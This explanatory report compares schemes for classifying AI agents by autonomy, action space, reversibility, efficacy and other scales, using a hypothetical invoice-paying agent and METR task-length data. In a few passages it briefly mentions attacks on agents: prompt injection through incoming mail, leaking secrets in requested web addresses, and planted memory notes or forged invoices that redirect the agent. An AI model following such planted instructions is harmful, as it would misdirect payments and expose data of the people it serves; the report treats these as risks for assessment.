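# Classifying AI agents and weighing their benefits and risks

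## What AI agents are and which of their characteristics matter for risk

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take a series of actions towards a goal. In most current agents the model is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The software around the model turns some of its output into operations on other computer systems, such as a web search, a database change or a bank transfer. Software developers have adopted agents quickly. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents to an April 2026 survey used agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 survey.

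A chatbot's wrong answer has an effect only if a person acts on it, but an AI agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by making a wrong payment. Governments, researchers and companies therefore sort agents into categories, which they use to decide how closely people should supervise an agent and whether to deploy it. Most of these classifications are based on how much the agent decides for itself, what it can do, and whether its actions can be undone.

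### How an agent works

A hypothetical invoice agent, which handles a company's bills, is the test case that every classification scheme discussed below has to categorize. It reads supplier invoices from email, matches them to orders and updates the ledger. It pays invoices of up to $5,000 without asking anyone, and asks a clerk to approve anything larger.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of such a system. A model does the planning. Plain-language instructions set the agent's role and limits, and memory holds information from earlier steps or jobs. Tools connect the model to other systems, which for the invoice agent are the mailbox, the order database, the ledger and the bank. The system also has controls, such as access permissions and requirements for human approval, and a log of what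 the agent did.

A loop makes these parts into an agent. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe it as ordinary programming. A program calls the model, reads the model's text as a request to use a tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text for the next call. It repeats these steps until some condition ends the loop. For example, when an invoice for $1,200 arrives by email, the program gives the model its instructions, the email and a list of tools. The model writes a request to look up the order number. The program runs the search and returns the order, which is for forty chairs at $30 each. The model compares the two documents, requests a ledger entry, receives confirmation that the entry exists, and requests the payment. If the search had found no such order, the model would have received that result and written something else, perhaps a second search under the supplier's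 name, which nobody had written into the program.

"Memory" is a slightly misleading word here. Osmond and Jego point out that in a standard deployment, the model does not change as it works. The program retrieves stored text and includes it in the model's input again. If the invoice agent seems to have learned a supplier's habits, there is a note about them on file, which someone can read, correct or delete.

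A chatbot may run on the same model as an AI agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) gives the example of travel planning, in which a generative system drafts an itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks that they do not clash with the traveller's other plans.

The contrast with a fixed workflow is less obvious, because a workflow can also contain a model. A programmer could build an invoice workflow with steps in a fixed order: a model extracts the total, ordinary code compares it with the order, and the code either pays the invoice or queues it for a clerk. The MACH Alliance, a software industry group, calls this "LLM-assisted, not agentic", because the model never influences which step comes next. The workflow can't resolve an invoice that covers parts of two orders and would leave it in the queue, but its behavior is predictable. The agent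 may resolve the same invoice by finding the second order, but it may also find the wrong one. According to IMDA, most business deployments mix the two, with fixed rules for some steps and some freedom for the model in others.

### Where the definitions disagree

There is no generally accepted definition of an agent, and even the leading developers emphasize different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is about what the user gets and Anthropic's is about what controls the process, so a fixed workflow that pays invoices unattended overnight could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

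*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), looks for common ground among existing definitions by breaking them into features and mapping these onto the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. Some of the counts given here come from PPC Land's trade-press report on the paper, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. All 18 sources compared mention objectives and outputs, usually actions, and most also mention autonomy. Influence on the environment and the ability to adapt appear often but not always, and only four sources mention data or input. The sources therefore broadly agree that an agent pursues objectives by acting with some independence, but they agree less on whether it must also adapt.

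The OECD also distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's summary of the paper, agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over a long period with little supervision. Others use the term more broadly, including IMDA, which applies "agentic AI system" to software made up of one or more agents.

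Osmond and Jego found the same split when they compared eleven documents on AI with the technical documentation of six developers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, and a European Commission report both use "agentic AI" only for groups of agents. New Zealand's guidance for businesses requires only one agent. Osmond and Jego call the group requirement an error, and their argument is convincing for questions of risk, because a single model that can write to a live database may do more damage than many models that only exchange messages. The wider usage is more practical, so an agentic AI system is best understood as one or more agents together with their tools, memory and controls.

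Osmond and Jego find other recurring mistakes. Several documents treat stored text as learning. Many describe agents in human terms, as systems that reason and weigh trade-offs, which they think leads regulators to focus on the model's supposed judgement rather than the permissions its developers gave it. For example, a payment limit that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the model producing the right text every time, whereas a limit holds whatever the model writes if the bank's interface refuses larger payments without a clerk's approval.

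Osmond and Jego also object to the "levels" of autonomy in the EU AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They argue that autonomy has no levels because a system either runs in a loop with tools or it does not. This is a fair account of the difference between a chatbot and an agent, but it does not show that all agents are equally autonomous. They themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the execution of a request, and a designer can require confirmation for some requests and not others. The invoice agent would be more autonomous if its limit were $50,000. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition also requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

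The survey's coverage has some limits. Its eleven documents include a bank's press release and an academic working paper, neither of which has regulatory force. For Singapore, it examines a general AI framework from 2020, although the country had published one specifically for agents in January 2026.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a system counts as agentic. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) requires, among other things, that an agentic system deliver finished work without human intervention at intermediate steps. The invoice agent therefore qualifies when it handles a $1,200 invoice but not when it handles one for $7,000, though the software is identical. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) handles this case better with a graded definition borrowed from Bommarito and colleagues, in which a system has minimal agency if it has a goal,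 can perceive and can act. It becomes agentic when it has further properties, including repeated cycles of perceiving and acting and the ability to adapt to feedback. The invoice agent meets the minimum and works in cycles, but whether it adapts depends on what the company does with the clerk's corrections.

### Autonomy, action space and reversibility

Three characteristics of an agent affect how much harm it could do, and they matter more than its label to someone deciding whether to deploy it. Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without human involvement. An agent told to use its own judgement has more autonomy than one that follows a detailed procedure. Each approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a human agrees, reduces its autonomy. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, which is determined by its tools and its permissions on them. For example,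 an agent with permission to read and send email through a mailbox tool has a larger action space than one with permission only to read it. Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action and its consequences, and how difficult or expensive that would be. Singapore's framework lists all three as factors in an agent's risk.

An agent's autonomy, its action space and the reversibility of its actions can vary independently. A research agent that searches public web pages overnight without supervision and writes a summary has high autonomy but a small action space, and it leaves almost nothing to undo. A personal assistant that has full control of someone's computer but needs consent before every click has an enormous action space and hardly any autonomy. Two agents can also match on both characteristics and differ in reversibility. Suppose each has one tool and needs no approval, but one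 moves old files into an archive folder and the other posts announcements to a company's public account. A file can be moved back in seconds, but deleting an announcement doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read it.

Autonomy is also a poor measure of sophistication. PPC Land reports that the OECD paper gives the example of a thermostat, which operates without human involvement but cannot reason about goals.

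In practice, the characteristics influence one another. A computer-use agent, which works through a screen, mouse and keyboard instead of a few purpose-built tools, can do anything a person could do at the same machine. A designer who gives an agent that access for convenience also lets it take many irreversible actions.

### What it means to undo an action

"Reversible" covers three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the system can return to its earlier state, what resources that takes, and whether anyone can undo the consequences.

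Undoing an agent's action does not always undo its effects. If an agent emails a confidential price list to the wrong customer, deleting the message from the sender's mailbox easily restores the mailbox, but the customer still knows the prices. Similarly, if an agent makes a private folder public for an hour, one click restores the old permissions, but any copies that strangers made in that hour remain.

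Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or program responsible must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. An audit log may meet the first condition and neither of the others. From this they build five classes of action, which the invoice agent can illustrate:

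| Class | Meaning | Possible example from the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading an order |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can return exactly | Editing a draft ledger entry that has a saved earlier version |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Paying twice a supplier that has agreed to refund duplicates |
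| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Paying the wrong account, where the bank must investigate |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the result | Sending one supplier's confidential terms to another |

Restoring a saved state can destroy work done after it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files with an agent's tool, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved original. This erased the second writer's work in all four test files. Merging the versions paragraph by paragraph removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but when both edits fell on the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly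 as it had before the agent acted, which counts as a perfect recovery by the first of the three questions.

Recovery also depends on the setting, so the name of an action does not determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of the three. Classification also depends heavily on judgement. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels with an AI assistant's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, partly because the review was based on different assumptions about who might have observed a change. One assisted review by a co-author is weak evidence about the quality of the labels, but it shows that two careful people could class the same tool differently.

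The idea of compensation comes from database researchers, who proposed in the 1980s that a long transaction be handled as a chain of steps, each paired with a second step that could counteract it if something later went wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies this idea to agents and separates what an agent has in its context from the changes it has made to the world. Only the changes to the world are hard to undo. An action that makes such a change counts as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensating is prohibitive, but this definition leaves open who judges the cost. A $40 fee to recall a payment is small if the payment was $4,900, but it is more than the full value of a $30 payment.

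*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification as an example of compensation, and classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible. The table above treats a duplicate payment less strictly because it assumes a supplier who has promised to cooperate. Both treatments are reasonable, because the settlement itself stays final even when the supplier refunds the money in a new transaction.

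Few agents can undo external effects such as payments. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes this ability from rolling back a stored fact and repairing a half-finished workflow. It finds that rollback is the rarest capability, and that rollback of external effects is rarer still. If the invoice agent paid a bill because someone had planted a false note in its memory, deleting the note would be simple, but most of the systems surveyed could not then trace which decisions had relied on it.

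### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Where both have numbers, the usual way to combine them is to multiply the probability of each harm by its cost and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Suppose, using invented figures, that the invoice agent makes a wrong ledger entry once in every 100 invoices and that each error costs $20 of a clerk's time to correct. The expected loss is $0.20 per invoice. Suppose also that the agent pays a forged invoice once in every 10,000 and loses $5,000 each time. That expected loss is $0.50 per invoice. Paying forged invoices therefore carries more than twice the risk of wrong ledger entries, even though it happens one-hundredth as often.

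Autonomy mostly affects the likelihood of harm, because when an agent is more autonomous, fewer people can catch an error before it takes effect. A checkpoint helps only if the clerk actually checks, and some clerks will not because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Likelihood also depends on outsiders. The invoice agent reads mail from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions.

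An agent's action space limits how severe the harm it causes can be, but that limit may be higher than it looks. For example, a rule that requires approval for any payment over $5,000 would still allow fifty unapproved payments of $4,900.

Reversibility determines how much of a loss remains once someone has noticed it. It is no substitute for severity, as Waghmare and Sufi stress, because an action whose harm can be compensated can still hurt people before the compensation arrives. An irreversible action can also do little harm, such as sending a thank-you note with a spelling mistake.

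### Older scales of automation

Researchers were sorting machines by level long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation for decisions shared between a person and a computer. At level 1, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human enough time to stop the action. From level 7, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ in what it tells the human afterwards. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

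The OECD paper has a similar but shorter scale, with four levels according to PPC Land: the system only recommends, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts entirely alone.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a single number was not enough to describe how automated a machine is. They divided automation into four types: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A system can have a high level of one type and a low level of another. For example, a radar display that collects and sorts everything but leaves each decision to a controller is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, but barely automated in selecting decisions and carrying them out.

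The best-known scale today is the six levels of driving automation that the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. At level 0 a human does all the driving, and at level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a human could. The middle levels differ in the driver's responsibility. At level 2 the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the car doesn't need a human to take over as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for. Several recent schemes for agents borrow this format, including one that defines five levels by the user's role.

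All of these scales are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. Moving from level 2 to level 3 may not add as much danger as moving from 3 to 4, and multiplying a level by a sum of money would produce a meaningless figure. The scales are also easier to apply to a single decision than to a whole system. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the invoice agent works at level 5 when a $7,000 invoice arrives, because it waits for the clerk. For a $1,200 invoice, it works at level 7 or above, depending on whether it reports the payment afterwards.

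## Profiles on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four scales instead of assigning a single level of automation: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's power to change its environment, given how much that environment matters. Goal complexity is the intricacy of the goals it can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and the four scores together form the agent's "agentic profile".

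They drew the scales from seven definitions of agents that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. In their reading, autonomy, efficacy and goals appear in all seven. Generality does not, but they include it because it helps forecast an agent's effects.

### The levels of autonomy, goal complexity and generality

The autonomy scale adapts SAE's levels of driving automation. It refers to a "principal", usually the person or group that directs the agent.

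| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates several tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
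| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works across most domains of human cognitive work |
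| 5 | Does every task without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | Can do all human cognitive tasks |

A goal can be complex because it takes many steps, offers many choices at each step, involves competing criteria, or includes a condition about what must not happen. Paying an invoice, for example, is a simpler goal than paying it early enough to earn a discount without overdrawing the account.

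Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not think developers should aim for A.5, because the principal loses control of the system. They make an exception only for a system with very limited abilities that reliably does what people intend and whose effects stay fully contained.

### How the efficacy matrix works

An AI adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them, even if both run on the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy in two steps.

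The first step is to judge the agent's causal impact within its environment. At the lowest level, observation only, the agent can change nothing. An agent with minor impact (labelled "constrained" in the matrix) has few actions or only weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. Intermediate impact means substantial, lasting changes, often to several systems at once. Comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment.

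The second step is to identify the type of environment. A simulated environment is a closed space that someone can often reset, such as a game. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, who read its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, it handles objects itself, and nobody can simply reset the result. The score is where the two judgements meet:

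| Causal impact | Simulated (+0) | Mediated (+1) | Physical (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained (1) | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate (2) | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive (3) | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Below the top row, each score is the sum of the two bracketed numbers, which are not in the paper. Impact adds 1, 2 or 3 points, and the environment 0, 1 or 2. An agent with intermediate impact in a physical environment therefore scores 2 + 2 = 4.

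The sum gives a step up in impact the same weight as a step up in environment. A program with complete control of a simulated city scores E.3, and so does a robot that can do only a few minor things in a real hospital. The two are unlikely to be equally dangerous, since resetting the simulation repairs all the damage, whereas even a weak robot can knock a patient over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the relative weights may need adjusting for particular uses. They describe the scores as rough judgements made in advance, which should be followed by a closer analysis of the system and its sector.

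They also suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility to the matrix. Reversibility already helps to separate the three environments, but it has no score of its own, so two agents in the same column can differ greatly in how reversible their work is. Speed does not affect the score, so an agent that makes one bad trade a day has the same efficacy as one that makes a thousand a minute if the assessor puts them in the same row.

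"Empowerment", a measure from earlier research on artificial agents, could quantify causal impact. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the boundaries between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.33 and 0.67. This measure is difficult to use for risk assessment because an agent may never sense the harm it does. For example, the invoice agent receives the same bank confirmation whether the money went to a supplier or a forger.

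### Four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems, none of them recent. AlphaGo is Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, and ChatGPT-3.5 is the 2022 chatbot without tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 Anthropic model, which they scored with tools such as control of a web browser. Waymo is a self-driving car.

| Scale | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
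|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy because it drives itself through real traffic, with remote staff available for unusual cases. It can only drive, so its generality is lower than that of ChatGPT-3.5, which can translate, advise and write code. But ChatGPT-3.5 affects the world only when a person acts on its answers.

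Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale except generality. Part of the difference comes from the tools rather than the model, so a profile describes a particular deployment. The same model could have a very different profile in another company's software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly, though they leave open how much an agent has to change before it counts as a different one.

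Some of the scores are debatable. AlphaGo gets E.1 because the rules of Go constrain it and it can affect only the outcome of a game. But its profile also includes complete mastery of that game, and an assessor who read mastery as comprehensive control would give it E.3, the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The lower score is defensible, since the opponent makes half the moves. The argument from rules is weaker, because a Waymo car cannot change traffic law either, yet its score of E.4 implies intermediate impact.

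ChatGPT-3.5's score for goal complexity has a similar problem. GC.3 requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals, but according to the profile, the chatbot lacks the reasoning to do this once goals become complex enough. GC.2 would be just as reasonable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did all the scoring themselves and don't report testing whether other assessors would agree.

### What oversight each scale calls for

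Each score is supposed to inform a different part of an agent's supervision. For autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at A.1, where the agent's actions are predictable, and suggest continuous monitoring at A.4, with a way for people to override the agent. For efficacy, an agent confined to a simulation may need only basic controls, while one that acts on the physical world needs thorough safety measures and an assessment of its likely impact.

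Goal complexity determines how people can check the agent's work. An agent that summarizes documents has a simple goal, and a tester can compare its summaries with human-written ones. This does not work when an agent produces a long plan full of trade-offs, because people may be unable to tell whether the plan is good. For these agents, the paper recommends research techniques such as scalable oversight, which breaks the evaluation of difficult work into stages, and interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings.

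An agent's generality affects who should regulate it. A regulator for one sector can deal with a specialized agent, but a general agent may bring the same fault into several sectors. It could also displace a wider range of workers.

These recommendations mostly concern the ends of the scales. Three of the four published profiles have an autonomy score of A.2 or A.3, for which the only guidance is that supervision should increase with independence. The paper also has no general rule for combining scores. The unsupervised research agent described earlier has high autonomy, which calls for continuous monitoring, but low efficacy, which suggests that basic controls would be enough. The exception for A.5 implies that low efficacy can sometimes compensate for high autonomy, but a deployer has to decide when.

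### Bank payments and read-only agents

The three environments leave out much of the work that businesses now give to agents. When an agent pays a bill through a bank's software interface, the environment is not mediated, because nobody has to interpret the agent's output or act on it, and it is not physical, because the agent doesn't handle any objects. The same is true of deleting a customer database, publishing a web page and executing market trades, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use trading as an example of high efficacy. They describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet as acting mainly through people but also "more directly" through requests to other software, and rate it E.3 without specifying where those requests belong in the matrix.

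Scoring reversibility separately would solve more of the problem than adding a fourth column for live digital systems, whose place in the order would be unclear. A completed payment may be harder to reverse than moving a box across a warehouse, while an edit to a draft is much easier to reverse. Until someone scores reversibility separately, a cautious assessor can put payments in the physical column, because their effects also persist and may be irreversible, which is what makes that column serious.

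The top row is misleading in a different way. A company might call an agent "observation only" because it is allowed to read files but not change them. If the agent then tells one employee another's salary, it has caused real harm, but an E.0 score would suggest there was nothing to control. An agent that can open web pages might also leak a secret by including it in the address of a page it requests, for instance after a prompt injection.

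Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could reply that an agent whose answers influence people at all is not observation only and belongs in the mediated column, where the lowest score above zero is E.2. That reading fits their definitions and ChatGPT-3.5's score, but it leaves the top row nearly empty, because an agent that reports nothing to anyone would be useless. Read-only permissions alone are therefore not enough reason for a deployer to score an agent E.0.

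### Task length as a measure of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest assessing goal complexity by the length of the tasks an agent can reliably complete, measured against human effort. They cite the method behind METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is informative because agents in early 2025 seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

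A time horizon does not describe how long an agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. These people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average.

METR's results before its November 2026 update showed that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. At that rate, the length grows 64-fold in two years. For the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant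 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The task set, as revised in January 2026, still had only 31 tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a ten-hour horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

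Equal ratios of task length also don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Levels of goal complexity based on time horizons would need boundaries that account for this.

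Task length is also an incomplete measure of goal complexity. Copying a thousand addresses takes a long time but involves no trade-offs, while deciding which of two patients to treat first can be quick but involves hard ones. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In two that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable software tasks is good evidence that an agent can manage many subgoals, but weaker evidence that it can choose sensible ones.

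An agent that succeeds at a task 50% of the time does not complete it "reliably". For example, a company would not keep using an agent that got half its invoice payments wrong.

Measures of other dimensions have similar gaps. Lassiter and Bent's collection of methods for evaluating agents includes an index that awards a point each time an agent uses the best tool, deducts a point for misuse and deducts half a point for ignoring a better tool. The index measures skill with tools, which differs from efficacy. An agent could get a perfect score while using a tool that can empty a bank account.

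### Profiles for a coding agent and the invoice agent

The profiles below are this report's estimates, not scores that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published. The first is for a hypothetical coding agent built on one of the best public models of late 2026. It receives a bug report or feature request, edits the code, runs tests and submits the change. An engineer must approve the change before it reaches customers.

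The coding agent's autonomy is A.3 because it does most of the work alone but relies on the engineer for the critical decision. Its efficacy is E.3 because its changes can be substantial and lasting but take effect only through a person. Its goal complexity is GC.4 because it can coordinate many difficult subgoals, as the growth in time horizons suggests, though the poor results on judgement count against GC.5. Its generality is G.3 because it can write documentation and analyse data as well as program.

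Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same profile, so the four scales do not reflect two years of rapid progress in the length of tasks that agents can complete. GC.4 is too broad, because an agent can stay at that level while the tasks it can manage become many times longer. Removing the engineer's approval would change the profile more than replacing the model did. The agent could then move to A.4, and its efficacy would be hard to score because it would be acting directly on live software.

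Two levels of autonomy seem to fit the invoice agent. It matches A.3 because it does most of its work alone but needs a clerk's input on large payments. It also matches A.4 because it does everything alone in certain circumstances, namely when the invoice is for $5,000 or less. A.3 is the better fit, because the definition of A.4 links human oversight to "aberrant behaviour", and a large invoice is not aberrant. The choice matters because continuous monitoring is recommended for A.4.

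Its efficacy could be anything from E.2 to E.4, depending on whether an assessor decides that a $5,000 limit makes its impact constrained or intermediate, and whether a bank payment is closer to the mediated or the physical column. Constrained impact in the physical column gives E.3, a reasonable compromise. Goal complexity is GC.2, because paying valid invoices correctly is one goal that takes a sequence of steps. Generality is G.2, because the agent handles a set of closely related clerical tasks.

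The full profile is A.3, E.3, GC.2, G.2. Because the agent's goal complexity is low, the company can test it simply, by running it on last year's invoices and comparing its decisions with the clerks'. The profile is less useful for setting the payment limit, because raising the limit from $5,000 to $50,000 would change at most one of the four scores.

It is also somewhat unclear whether an assessor should score an agent's job or its abilities. The levels of goal complexity and generality describe what an agent "is able" to do. GC.2 and G.2 describe the invoice agent's job, but the model inside it may be able to do far more than process invoices. Those wider abilities would matter if an attacker used a forged invoice to give the agent a different goal, although its tools would still limit what it could do.

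### Two typologies with eight dimensions

Two other classifications from 2025 divide agents more finely. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, a project led from the University of York, rate any AI system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions:

- how little the designers specified in advance, and how well the system adapts to change;
- the breadth and the depth of its functions;
- the diversity of its operating environment, and how quickly that environment changes;
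- its independence from human intervention, and its independence from human oversight.

The result is a pattern on an eight-axis chart, with 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible combinations. Porter and colleagues criticize the four-scale scheme for combining independence from intervention with independence from oversight. Separating the two is a real improvement. If a clerk watched every payment on a live screen but rarely stepped in, the invoice agent would score high on independence from intervention and low on independence from oversight. A single autonomy score would not distinguish this arrangement from one in which nobody watched. The chart can also reveal bad combinations, such as a rigidly specified system in an environment that changes quickly.

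INSYTE, however, has no equivalent of efficacy. Its two environmental dimensions measure how varied and changeable a system's environment is, not how much harm the system could do in it. An agent that can only read a ledger might therefore produce the same pattern as one that can also alter it.

Porter and colleagues had sixteen researchers and practitioners try INSYTE in two rounds, and counted "some effort" as acceptably easy. Four of the seven people in the first round found the process acceptably easy, as did all nine in the second, after the team had clarified the wording. Fifteen of the sixteen thought the framework could be useful in their work. The questionnaire covered ease and usefulness, so the results don't show how often two people would assign the same system the same levels.

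Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also use eight dimensions, but with levels from 0 to 3, the highest of which is speculative. Four dimensions make up "cognitive agency": knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and alignment with norms. The other four make up "environmental agency": perception, interaction, mode of operation and use of context. A total of 6 or more out of 12 counts as high, which produces four types of agent. They tested the scheme on products from OpenAI and Microsoft as these stood in February 2025:

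| System | What it did | Cognitive total | Environmental total | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | Answered single questions | 4 | 2 | Simple agent |
| Deep Research | Researched and wrote reports | 7 | 3 | Research agent |
| Copilot Agents | Automated repeatable office tasks | 5 | 6 | Task agent |
| Operator | Carried out tasks on websites | 8 | 6 | Complex agent |

The typology includes several features that the four scales lack, such as whether an agent runs continuously and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Both matter for the invoice agent, since a continuous agent can repeat an error all weekend and a false note in its memory can affect later payments.

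Wissuchek and Zschech developed the dimensions from earlier literature and then had Deep Research apply them to 43 systems and propose revisions. They checked its work but could not verify all of its citations. Some of their own scores for the four products are estimates, because the developers had not published enough detail.

The totals are less helpful than the separate scores because they add up ordinal levels, so one point can make up for another that means something different. A system that processes sound and video, runs continuously and remembers what it has seen would reach 6 on environmental agency even if it could take no action. Better alignment with norms also raises an agent's cognitive total, so teaching the invoice agent to recognize and respect confidentiality could move it from "task agent" to "complex agent" while making it safer.

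## Five levels of autonomy defined by the user's role

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's autonomy by how much of the work it does alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rate it by what remains for the user to do. At their five levels, the user is an operator (L1), a collaborator (L2), a consultant (L3), an approver (L4) or an observer (L5). They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, and Singapore's government framework also uses the roles.

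The level names are easy to confuse with those in a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent compare with this scheme. That scale names its levels after the AI's role, so its "consultant" (level 2) is an AI that contributes when a person calls on it. In the scheme by Feng and colleagues, the "consultant" (level 3) is the person.

### One research request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent, changing only how it involves the user. The agent's model can operate a computer through the screen, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The agent and the user share a computer. At every level, the user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

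At L1, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent offers to complete lines of code, suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, and summarizes a report when the user clicks a button. It carries out a suggestion only if the user accepts it.

At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The agent then reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

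At L3, the agent does most of the planning and research, but it asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. A user who wants to see the research questions before any data analysis has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over.

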